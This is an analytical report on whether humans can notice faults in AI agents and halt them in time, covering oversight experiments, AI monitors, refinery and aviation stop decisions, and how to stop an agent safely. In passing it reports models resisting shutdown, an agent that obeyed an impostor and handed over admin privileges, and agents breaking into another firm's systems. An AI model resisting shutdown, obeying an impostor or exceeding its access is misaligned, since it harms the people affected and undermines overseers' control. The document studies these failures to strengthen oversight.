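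Firms can remove the time a person would have to step in. An employer that sends automatic rejections within seconds may lose a good candidate to another job before anyone looks at the ranking, and an online lender may refuse a customer immediately. The Act's high-risk list also includes safety components in electricity supply and road traffic, where a wrong action may cause harm almost immediately. Article 14 normally doesn't cover a coding agent with access to a live database, even though such an agent could do irreversible harm in seconds.

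The table shows roughly how long different kinds of system take to cause harm. Only two rows use observed times, each from a single case. The others are estimates based on how such systems normally work.

| Kind of system | Typical time to harm | What makes the harm final | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety component in a power grid | under a second to minutes | equipment fails or people lose power | estimate |
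| Agent that emails customers | seconds | the recipient reads the message | estimate; Anthropic counted irreversible actions but did not time them |
| Agent that can delete live data | seconds for records not yet backed up, up to weeks for the rest | the last usable copy is gone | estimate |
| Payments agent | seconds to days | the bank can no longer recall the payment | estimate; the 10 seconds in the worked example are invented |
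| Agent stealing from a database | 2 to 6 hours at most | the data leaves the victim's systems | observed: Anthropic's account of one example operation |
| Credit assessment | minutes to days | the applicant loses the purchase or the home | estimate |
| Coding agent whose work people review before release | hours to days | the faulty code goes live and does damage | estimate; only the agent's running time is measured |
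| CV screening | days to weeks | the employer fills the post | estimate |
| Agent running an office vending machine | about a month for the losses to build up | the money is spent | observed: the one experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe |

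## How quickly can a person notice a fault and decide to stop?

Whether the overseer can stop a system before it causes harm depends mostly on how quickly they can see a sign of trouble, recognise it as a fault, decide that it justifies a halt, and press the button.

Researchers have timed some of these steps, but for others they have measured only success rates, because many people never notice the fault. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of how work between people and agents goes wrong, lists undetected failures separately from visible ones that leave no time to intervene. In the timing test, a fault that nobody detects has an infinite time to stop, so the share of overseers who catch a fault matters at least as much as their speed.

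Pressing a stop button takes less time than noticing a fault and deciding to stop. People react to an expected signal in about a quarter of a second, and finding the right command in an admin console probably takes a few seconds more, if the overseer is willing to use it.

### Seeing the signal

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts how the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens. He built a test in which a pointer moved around a blank clock face in one-second steps and occasionally jumped two steps at once. Volunteers watched it for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour.

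Psychologists call this fall in performance the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review 75 years of research on it and describe two possible causes. Watchers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may start to need more evidence before reporting one. According to *Beyond detection rate*, the share of signals caught can't show which cause is responsible.

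An overseer may be slow to react to a fault even when she is wide awake. A clerk who has watched five hundred correct payments has good reason to expect the next one to be correct too, and may need a glaring error before she reacts.

Mackworth's volunteers kept watching the clock, but people supervising AI may look away. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve regular users of AI for *Looks Fine to Me*, and one of them scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background. If an overseer looks at the screen once every ten minutes, a fault that begins at a random moment will be five minutes old on average before the overseer has a chance to notice it. The experiments on supervising agents leave out this delay because they put the agent's work directly in front of the participant.

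### Recognising it as a fault

Someone looking at a wrong result may still accept it because of automation bias. In the classic 1999 experiment on this, by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to point out, while students without an aid noticed 97%. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

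Later research also gives little reason to assume that a person and a machine will correct each other's mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that there is no clear standard for judging whether overseers have the awareness of automation bias that Article 14(4)(b) calls for. They suggest experiments in which overseers monitor a system for a set time and testers count the faults the overseers catch.

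Dissanayake and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a coding agent. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each used the agent to write six short functions. Two of the six contained a silent defect, meaning the code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the task's requirements. For example, a billing function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks did not prove the code correct.

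The researchers had usable results for 71 silent defects and recorded how far people got with each:

| Step | Cases that got this far |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28 of 71, or 39%. The largest drop was between the first two rows. Most people checked, but many only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to review its own work. They could have caught the billing defect by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the balance was not zero. In five cases, people had evidence of the defect on the screen but did not understand it.

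Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes repairs, so it doesn't measure noticing alone, but it is far longer than the seconds a fast agent allows. Participants also often didn't realize they had checked too little. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect.

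A visible failure made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task whose checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group contained only six people, so the drop is suggestive at best. More encouragingly, the share of defects fixed rose from 28% in the first round of tasks to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first solutions did. Some of that rise may come from practice with the format, but it suggests that overseers can learn from feedback.

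Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The developers found agents' code hard to review and sometimes took a similar shortcut, treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

Having more time does not guarantee that people will notice a fault. In one of three small studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, twelve employees of a technology firm judged whether an agent had answered questions correctly. They spent an average of six and a half to nine minutes on each answer, depending on how the researchers presented the agent's steps, though thinking aloud slowed them down. They rejected only 39% to 65% of the wrong answers. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

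### Judging a single action

The best measurements of how long the decision takes come from experiments on approval prompts, where the agent waits for an answer. These prompts make the overseer's task easier because they show the exact action before it happens, while a person watching a running agent has to find the action first.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each approved or refused twelve requests. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks permission to send a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, but the agent has built the file from the raw invoices. A plain permission prompt doesn't include that fact.

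People who saw only a plain prompt took a median of 16.3 seconds and refused 45% of the bad requests. A second group saw the user's restriction and a full log of what the agent had done. The extra information raised the refusal rate to 67.5% but more than doubled the time, to 38.6 seconds.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes another experiment, in which 113 Americans who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action spent 142 seconds on all 18, or about 8 seconds per action, and blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions. They may have had good reason to allow some of the rest. For example, 30 of the 34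 allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes by far the largest test, which is also the one in which people did worst. In it, 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it.

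| Experiment | Bad requests each person saw | Bad requests refused | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% | 16.3 s (median) |
| Hossain and colleagues, full log | 6 of 12 | 67.5% | 38.6 s (median) |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 8 s (mean) |
| Anthropic, coding agent | 1 per session | 13.6% | not reported |

The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the pattern fits the research on vigilance. People expected trouble and caught much of it when about half the requests were bad, but when only one was bad, they mostly approved it. Real overseers are closer to the second situation, so the smaller experiments probably overstate how many bad requests overseers would catch.

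Anthropic's figure also calls for caution, because the company published it to justify replacing human approval with its own automatic check, and the testers had none of their own files at risk. Anthropic also reports that people refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like a vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages describe different people. Testers who click quickly also get through more prompts, which could explain part of the drop.

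Yan also tested letting people decide in advance. Thirty-five participants set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" 81% of the time, then approved two-thirds of the overreach that the agent asked them about. Overall, they blocked about 40% of overreach, less than the people who had no rules. This counts against Baum and colleagues' proposal that people decide more before the agent starts. However, a research leader with a detailed policy might do better than someone answering four questions in a paid study.

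### What users do in practice

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the prompts are probably for harmless commands, so even a careful user would approve most of them. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. They seem more interested in the agent's plan than in the individual commands it uses to carry it out.

Many users avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had set the agent to approve everything, and in 31 the prompt had not told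 the user enough to judge the action. (Some reports fell into both groups.)

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than from growing trust.

People who stop approving individual actions may still supervise the agent. Anthropic found that experienced users approved far fewer actions individually than new users but interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5%. Among its own staff, however, Anthropic reports that interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These figures don't include the number of turns that deserved an interruption, so a fall could mean better agents or less attentive people. Users may also interrupt simply because they changed their minds.

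### How many agents can one person watch?

Suppose an overseer watches N agents, each taking k actions an hour, and needs s seconds to judge each action. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the overseer is fully occupied when:

N × k × s = 3,600

Anthropic's internal agents made a decision roughly every 80 seconds, or about 45 an hour (k = 45). At the 8 seconds per action in Yan's experiment, one person could check ten of these agents, but only two at the 38.6 seconds that people needed to read a full log. The faulty payments agent in the worked example sends a payment every 2 seconds (k = 1,800), so checking it would take four people even at 8 seconds per action.

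These limits assume that actions arrive evenly and that nobody takes a break. In practice actions bunch together and a queue forms well before the overseer is fully occupied. If actions arrive at random and each takes the same time to judge, the average wait is:

wait = ρ × s ÷ (2 × (1 − ρ))

where ρ is the share of the overseer's time already taken up. With s = 38.6 seconds, the wait is about 19 seconds at half capacity and nearly three minutes at 90%. All of it adds to the time to stop, before the overseer has even looked at the action. A firm that staffs its oversight efficiently, with little idle time, will therefore make it slower.

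The obvious response is to check only a sample. If the overseer looks at a share p of the actions and recognises a fault with probability d when looking at it, then:

chance of catching a single fault = p × d

Twenty agents that each take 45 actions an hour produce 900 actions an hour. Someone who spends 38.6 seconds on each action can check about 93 of them in that time, or 10%. If she recognises 67.5% of the faults she looks at, as people with the full log did, her chance of catching any one fault is about 7%.

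Sampling works better when the fault repeats. If each check is independent, the chance of catching at least one of n faulty actions is:

1 − (1 − p × d)ⁿ

For ten faulty actions this comes to about 52%, and for forty about 94%, but by then most of the forty have happened. The checks may also not be independent, since someone who doesn't understand why the first payment is wrong is likely to miss the second for the same reason. Checking a sample of actions has a decent chance of ending a long run of errors but is very unlikely to stop a single irreversible one.

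An overseer can cover more agents by reviewing only selected actions. If only 0.8% of actions were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, and software could identify them perfectly, one person spending 38.6 seconds on each irreversible action could cover about 260 agents. But the software would have to look beyond single actions, because sending report.csv to an approved auditor seems harmless until someone traces where the file came from.

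### Alarms, summaries and AI monitors

Defenders of stop buttons can reply that nobody expects an overseer to watch raw logs, since she can use an alarm to know when to look and a good summary to understand what she sees. In the worked example, the clerk took 60 seconds to notice the wrong payments. Suppose an alarm had sounded at the first one, and she had then needed 33 seconds to judge it and 10 to press the button and halt the agent. Seventeen payments would have become final instead of forty, saving €23,000.

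The 33 seconds comes from a third version of the prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested. It held the same facts as the full log but summarized the combined effect of the agent's steps in one place. With this summary, people refused 75.8% of the bad requests, compared with 67.5% with the log, and decided about five seconds faster. The gain in accuracy is uncertain because the range of plausible values includes zero. For faults that depended on a chain of steps, people did equally well with the summary and the log.

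Summaries can also make people overconfident in an agent's work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a summary that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their twelve participants found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

AI monitors have the strongest results. Hossain and colleagues built one that tracks which data an agent used to make each file, relying on a record of the agent's actions instead of the agent's own account. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the researchers let it block actions automatically, the share of unsafe effects that went ahead fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent, with a small loss of legitimate work. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that its testers saw. Since August 2026, this check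 has replaced user approval as the default in Claude Code on most subscription plans.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users had chosen their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

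Even after an alarm signals a possible fault, a person must still decide whether to stop the system. In another part of Yan's experiment, an AI model let eight of the 18 actions through and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that overreached. The 44 participants had fewer prompts to answer and spent longer on each, about 12 seconds, yet they blocked only 53.9% of the overreaching actions. The prompts did not explain why the model had referred the action, so a warning that gave the reason might have worked better.

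If an overseer acts only on a monitor's alarm, the monitor must flag a fault and the overseer must agree before the fault is stopped. With the figures from Hossain and colleagues, this would stop about 68% of faults (0.892 × 0.758), compared with 89% if the monitor blocked everything it flagged. The overseer makes the system less safe in this calculation, but she can release good actions that the monitor has flagged by mistake.

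A monitor may raise many false alarms. Suppose one action in a thousand is faulty, and a monitor flags 89% of the faulty actions and 1% of the good ones. Out of 100,000 actions, it will raise 89 true alarms and 999 false ones. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes security analysts sifting through large numbers of alerts, most of them false, and calls the work tedious and monotonous. An overseer who has dismissed eleven false alarms in a row will probably be quick to dismiss the twelfth, so the vigilance problem moves from watching the system to checking its alarms.

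In Anthropic's experiment, people caught few of the dangerous commands that the automatic monitor missed. The monitor let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of those. Using both together would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is easier to defend for an engineer examining one important change than for someone who has already answered dozens of prompts that afternoon.

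## Why do people with a working stop button hesitate to use it?

Even an overseer who notices a fault in time may not press the button. In February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a subway station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed McCluskey for more than twenty minutes. The danger was clearly visible and anyone could press the marked stop button beside them, but nobody used it until a transit employee stopped the escalator. McCluskey died ten days later.

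A passer-by would have lost almost nothing by pressing that button. Stopping a refinery or breaking off a landing has far greater consequences, and the person who does it usually has to explain the decision to a boss.

### The Chevron Richmond fire

On 6 August 2012, at about 3:50 p.m., an operator at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, found a puddle of oil under a pipe. The pipe carried hot, flammable oil, and the operator saw no way to isolate it from the rest of the unit.

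*Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's final investigation report, describes the next two hours and forty minutes. The pipe was leaking about 40 drops a minute, which the supervisors thought was serious, but not serious enough to justify a shutdown. Inspectors told them the pipe wall should last until 2016. About forty people gathered at the leak over the afternoon. They decided to strip off the pipe's insulation to find the cause, which would help them choose between a repair and a shutdown.

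Firefighters kept stripping insulation from the pipe after white vapour appeared. When some of the oil-soaked insulation caught fire, they put it out and used water jets to knock off more. Managers decided to shut the unit down only when oil was spraying from the pipe, and a shutdown takes hours. The vapour cloud engulfed nineteen employees and then ignited at 6:33 p.m. All of them survived. About 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment in the following weeks.

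Chevron's policy gave every employee "stop-work authority", the power to halt any job that looked unsafe. Some workers recommended shutting the unit down, but none of them formally used this authority. One gave his opinion and walked away, leaving the decision to the head operator. Another asked whether they should stop and think again, and the managers replied that it was an emergency. He let the matter drop and later told investigators, "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself."

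The refinery had already shown signs of the problem. In a 2008 survey of 389 operators and mechanics, 95% said they wanted to be able to stop anyone's unsafe work at any time, but only 68% said they would do it. In April 2010, another leaking pipe stayed in service for two days despite the operators' safety concerns.

Employees had used their stop-work authority successfully when someone skipped a step in a procedure or wore the wrong protective equipment. Those jobs are cheap to interrupt and the violation is easy to see, whereas stopping work over a dripping pipe is expensive and the danger is uncertain.

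An early shutdown might not have prevented the rupture, since it would have taken hours to complete. But it could have begun at four o'clock, and the Board found that the attempts to locate and contain the leak made it worse. In this case, people noticed the fault in plenty of time but spent most of that time deciding what to do.

### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, exploded on the evening of 6 July 1988, and 167 people died. It shared pipelines with neighbouring platforms, including Tartan and Claymore. According to the Loss Prevention Bulletin, a chemical engineering journal, the gas line to Tartan ruptured at about 10:20 p.m. and the one to Claymore an hour later.

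Meanwhile the neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil, for about an hour according to an account on the anonymous blog moonmetrix. The account argues that closing the oil lines would probably have helped, because oil from all three platforms met in one pipeline on its way to shore. Acting faster on the gas lines would almost certainly not have helped, because nobody could have released the pressure in time.

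Piper Alpha shows that people can leave a stop unused during a disaster, but it is weaker evidence than Chevron Richmond of why they do. People often blame the delay on managers' fear of stopping production, while the blog gives another reason, that the first explosions cut communications between the platforms. A manager who can't find out how bad a fire is may keep pumping even if he is willing to stop.

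### Pilots who land anyway

Airline pilots have a clearer rule than the Chevron workers had. If an approach is "unstable" below a set height, for example because the aircraft is too fast or descending too steeply, most airlines require the crew to break off the landing and climb away (a "go-around").

Airline pilots rarely go around, meaning abandon a landing and climb away, when an unstable approach requires it. In *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report to the Flight Safety Foundation, Blajev and Curtis (2017) found that only about 3% of unstable approaches end in the required go-around. Around 4% of all approaches are unstable, so in a thousand approaches about forty crews should go around and about one does. Blajev and Curtis estimate that going around could prevent about half of all airline accidents, though they acknowledge that the underlying studies are somewhat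 subjective.

Fear of punishment doesn't explain much of this hesitation. The project surveyed 2,340 pilots, and only 3% to 7%, depending on the group, said their company reprimanded pilots for going around. Between 43% and 50% said it reprimanded pilots for continuing an unstable approach.

In a small experiment within the survey, researchers randomly asked pilots to recall either a go-around or an unstable approach they had continued; all of them had recently done both. On a six-point scale, pilots recalling a go-around rated the risk from the instability at 4.2 on average, compared with 2.4 for those recalling a landing. Social pressure mattered too, though apparently less. Pilots who had continued reported slightly more pressure from colleagues to land and were far less likely to remember anyone prompting the crew to go around (13%, compared with 56% of those who went around).

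Memory may exaggerate the difference in perceived risk, since an approach that ended safely is likely to seem less dangerous afterwards. But pilots who continued tended to agree that they should not have done so, while pilots who had gone around strongly disagreed that going around had been the wrong decision.

Pilots also have some reason to doubt the rule. Most of those who continued reported a fairly normal landing, and many considered their company's criteria unrealistic. Going around also carries risks. Crews reported that about one in ten go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits.

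### The operator's decision rule

A simple rule describes the choice in all these cases. An operator who thinks only of her own interests will stop a system if:

p × L > C

Here p is the probability that the danger is real, L is the loss she would personally bear if it were real and she carried on, and C is the loss she would bear from a false alarm.

Suppose a clerk oversees an AI agent that makes payments for a city council. She sees an odd payment and thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent is faulty. If it is, the public will lose €400,000 unless she stops it. If it isn't, stopping it will cost the public €5,000 in late payments and wasted staff time.

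For the public, the expected loss from carrying on is 0.05 × €400,000 = €20,000. That is four times the cost of a false alarm, so she should stop the agent.

The clerk's own interests are different. If the fault is real and she lets the agent run, she will lose a bonus of €4,000. If she stops a healthy agent, she will face an angry manager and an evening of extra work, which she would pay €500 to avoid. Her expected loss from carrying on is 0.05 × €4,000 = €200, so she is better off leaving the button alone. (Strictly, she pays the €500 only if the alarm is false, which makes it €475 on average. This doesn't change the answer.)

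Stopping is worthwhile when the probability of a real fault exceeds C divided by L. That threshold is 1.25% for the public and 12.5% for the clerk. When the probability falls between the two, stopping is worthwhile for the public but not for her.

The calculation assumes that a halt would prevent the whole loss. If it would prevent only a share s of it, the rule becomes:

p × s × L > C

A slow stop therefore also gives people less reason to press the button. If the clerk thinks half the money will be gone before the stop takes effect, her expected benefit from stopping falls from €200 to €100. She can wait for better evidence to become surer of p, but s shrinks while she waits. The people at Chevron Richmond faced this trade-off when they stripped the insulation to learn how serious the leak was.

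Pilots are a useful check on the rule because L includes their own lives, so their interests are close to those of the passengers. They continue mainly because they think p is very low. Protecting people from blame lowers C, but it won't help much if they don't believe there is any danger.

### Making it cheaper to stop

An employer or a law can change the clerk's incentives in several ways. In the table, she still sees a 5% chance of a fault. The amounts of money are invented.

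| Measure | Expected personal loss from carrying on | Personal cost of a false alarm | Her choice | Probability at which she would stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €200 | €500 | carry on | 12.5% |
| Protection from reprisal cuts the cost of a false alarm | €200 | €150 | stop | 3.75% |
| A duty to stop, with a penalty that raises L to €12,000 | €600 | €500 | stop | about 4.2% |
| Protection from reprisal, plus praise worth €100 to her | €200 | €50 | stop | 1.25% |

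In the last row, her threshold falls to the public's. More praise would make her stop too often, because each false alarm still costs the public €5,000. Owners of simple stop buttons also worry about unnecessary stops. Perez reports that Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator buttons for fear that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

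The evidence that protecting people from punishment makes them more willing to stop is mixed. Chevron's workers had permission to stop work, and pilots are seldom reprimanded for abandoning a landing, yet both groups mostly carried on. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also cites a 2010 survey of 2,600 workers, mainly in oil and gas services, who said they intervened in only 39% of the unsafe acts they saw. They held back because they worried that the other person would become angry or defensive, or because they doubted that they could stop the work effectively. A law can forbid employers to dismiss someone for a false alarm, but it can do little to prevent colleagues from reacting badly.

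A duty to stop has little effect if nobody checks whether people obey it. Pilots already have such a duty on paper. Blajev and Curtis mention a couple of airlines that put their compliance close to 100%, which suggests that the usual 3% isn't inevitable, though the figures come from off-the-record conversations. They recommend that airlines set targets for compliance and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. They also think automatic warnings of an unstable approach could be the most effective measure. A warning can correct pilots' low estimate of p, which protection from blame doesn't change.

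On Toyota's production lines, any worker can pull a cord when something looks wrong. A team leader comes to help, and the line stops only if they can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the workstation. Most pulls, including false alarms, therefore cause little disruption, and managers are supposed to welcome them. The system is a good model for an AI overseer's stop button, but the design alone doesn't show how much of the workers' willingness to pull the cord comes from the low disruption and how much from managers' praise.

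Reminding people that they may stop a machine could help too. After McCluskey's death, Boston's transit authority ran a campaign telling riders to use the emergency buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July 2026, someone pressed the stop button within about two minutes. That is encouraging, but it is only one case, and news coverage of the death may have helped as much as the campaign did.

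The Chemical Safety Board prefers rules, set in advance, for when a plant must stop. After the fire, Chevron adopted a procedure that would require a shutdown for a similar leak. An operator then has to judge whether the leak meets the written conditions, which is easier than estimating the chance of disaster while forty people wait for an answer. But the procedure, like an automatic trip, covers only faults that someone foresaw.

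California took a different approach in its refinery rules after the fire. According to Perez, employers must let any worker recommend a shutdown when the process poses a danger, and must let the qualified operator who runs the unit order one. Recommending a shutdown is roughly what some of the Chevron workers did on the day of the fire, so the operator's power to order one is probably the more useful change, because it gives the decision to a named person who knows the plant. The Board had asked for a stronger rule that would give workers the right to stop work they considered unsafe until the employer resolved the problem or the regulator intervened.

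This evidence mostly supports the critics, who say that giving people a button doesn't mean they will decide to use it. It also gives defenders some support. The Chevron worker who feared "flack" might have acted if a law had protected him, and a manager can ignore a company policy more easily than a law. But these investigations don't compare similar workplaces with and without a legal right to stop, so nobody can tell from them how large the effect would be.

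Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to give overseers authority and support. It doesn't specify how deployers should treat an overseer who halts a system that turns out to be working properly. A firm could comply and still penalize overseers for every false alarm.

### Halting a running AI system

No public investigation of an AI incident yet seems to include staff explaining why they held back from stopping a system. Perez found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 incidents of AI harm, but we can't tell from that figure how often someone considered a stop and decided against it. The claim that overseers of AI agents will hesitate as refinery workers do therefore rests on analogy.

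The analogy is fairly strong, because how people decide whether to stop depends more on their job than on the machine. If anything, an overseer at a desk has less reason to stop than the Chevron workers, who still deferred to the managers while standing near a leaking pipe that could have killed them.

There is also some direct evidence that people will stop a system when doing so has little downside. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent regularly interrupt it. An interruption takes them a few seconds, and most of them probably don't have to justify it to anyone.

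The best-documented case of a firm halting a running AI service is Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026. Anthropic was following a government order, so the case doesn't show that it would have stopped on its own. Perez cites a report that it had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic argued that the weakness that prompted the order was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. In terms of the decision rule, it thought p was low, and it would bear much of the cost of a false alarm.

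An outside authority can force a stop that the operator would not choose. But officials don't bear all the harm from a false alarm, so they may order too many stops where a firm would order too few. Access to the models returned in stages after Anthropic trained a filter to block the demonstrated weakness. The public model was fully available again on 1 July, nineteen days after the order.

OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-5.6 that summer at the government's request, though under protest. Delaying a release is easier than halting a running system, because customers don't yet depend on the new model.

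When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face had good reason to act quickly because it bore the loss and gained nothing from letting the agents continue. It stopped them without knowing where they came from. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later. That delay is evidence that OpenAI failed to notice sooner, but it doesn't show that anyone there hesitated.

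Deployers often have an incentive to keep a system running. If an employer suspects that its CV-screening agent is biased, stopping the agent delays hiring, while the rejected applicants bear most of the harm if it keeps running. The employer therefore has a reason to delay, and Article 26(5) gives it some leeway over when to suspend the system.

A halt becomes more expensive as more people depend on the system. Suppose fifty councils use the same payments agent, and the vendor can halt it only for all of them at once. A false alarm now costs 50 × €5,000 = €250,000. If the suspected fault affects only one council, the public would still lose €400,000 if the fault is real, so the vendor should stop the agent only if the chance of a real fault is above 62.5%. If the fault would affect all fifty councils, the possible loss is also fifty times larger, so the threshold stays at 1.25%.

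Hesitating can therefore be right for both the public and the operator when the only available stop is too broad. Anthropic had this problem in June, when an order about foreign nationals forced it to cut off every user. If the vendor in the example could halt the agent for a single council, a false alarm would cost €5,000 again, and stopping would be worthwhile on a much weaker suspicion.

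## What is a safe halted state for an AI agent?

An AI agent is in a safe halted state when it does nothing further and what it leaves behind creates no new danger. Pressing a stop button can itself cause damage. If an agent stops halfway through moving customer records between two databases, some records may end up in both and others in neither. Article 14 requires a halt in a "safe state" but does not define the term for software, though engineers have decades of experience with the same problem in machinery.

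### How machines stop

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three kinds of stop:

- Category 0 cuts the power at once.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and keeps the power on.

A category 0 stop is simple and needs very little equipment, but it can stop the machine abruptly. A robot arm swinging a heavy part may need power to brake smoothly, which calls for category 1. Category 2 suits a machine that pauses between operations and needs its motors to hold a position. The standard allows category 0 or 1 for an emergency stop but not category 2, presumably because a machine that still has power can start moving again.

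Even an escalator may need two kinds of stop. Perez describes a "glide stop" on Washington's escalators that slowed the steps to a halt within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres) when staff stopped an escalator for ordinary reasons. The emergency button stops it immediately, which can make riders fall.

In a chemical plant, a sudden stop can cause the disaster it was supposed to prevent. Suppose a pump circulates cooling water around a reaction that gives off heat. If the operator cuts all the power, the pump stops but the reaction continues, and the vessel may overheat and burst. It is safer to stop feeding in raw material, keep the cooling on until the temperature falls, and then turn off the pump.

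Industrial plants also have automatic shutdown systems that use sensors and valves to bring the process to a defined safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. Engineers often design them so that the valves move to their safe positions when power is lost. This makes a power cut much less dangerous, but only because someone worked out the safe position of each valve beforehand.

The shutdown system also has to be isolated from whatever might go wrong. According to Perez, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017 found malware that attackers had written to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They found it only because the malware had accidentally shut the plant down.

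### The software equivalents

An AI agent consists mainly of a model that produces text, including requests to use tools, and an ordinary program that carries out those requests. When a user asks the agent to send an email, the model only produces a request, and the program, which has access to the email account, sends the email.

The closest equivalent of a category 0 stop is to kill the program or cut the power to its server. In a category 1 stop, other software would block new actions, finish or cancel the ones under way, and then revoke the agent's access to accounts and tools. A category 2 stop would treat actions the same way but leave the agent paused with its access intact.

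The right kind of stop depends on what the agent is doing. If it is deleting files from a local disk, the user loses more data every second, so killing the program is probably best. A payments agent needs a category 1 stop because money may still be moving through a bank. Category 2 is enough when a coding agent has misunderstood its instructions and the user wants to correct it and carry on. But an emergency stop for an agent should end with its access revoked, for the same reason that emergency stops on machines end with the power off.

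A faulty agent may cancel the wrong things if asked to clean up after itself, even though it has the best record of what it was doing. Perez also reviews experiments in which some models resisted shutdown, so a stop should not depend on the model's cooperation. Because an ordinary program carries out the model's requests, an operator can close an account or cut a connection whatever the model outputs.

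An agent can also stop too readily. In one case Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. It did so, and also deleted its files and gave him its administrative privileges. The software that receives stop commands therefore has to check who sent them, and it should run outside the agent.

### Six places to halt an agent

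Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agent, and something survives a halt at each of them.

| Place | What a halt there does | What survives | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | stops it from producing new instructions | instructions it has already issued | model provider |
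| Interfaces to tools and services | cuts the agent off from a tool | the program, which may retry or find another route | deployer |
| The server that runs the agent's program | ends the program | tool calls already sent; the program can also start again elsewhere | deployer or cloud operator |
| The servers that run the model | stops the model from answering requests | the program, with its tool calls already sent | model provider |
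| The chips | withholds computing power | chips already in use, because export controls cover buying chips, not running them | chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | turns off the equipment | effects on outside systems, though the logs may not survive | utility or data centre |

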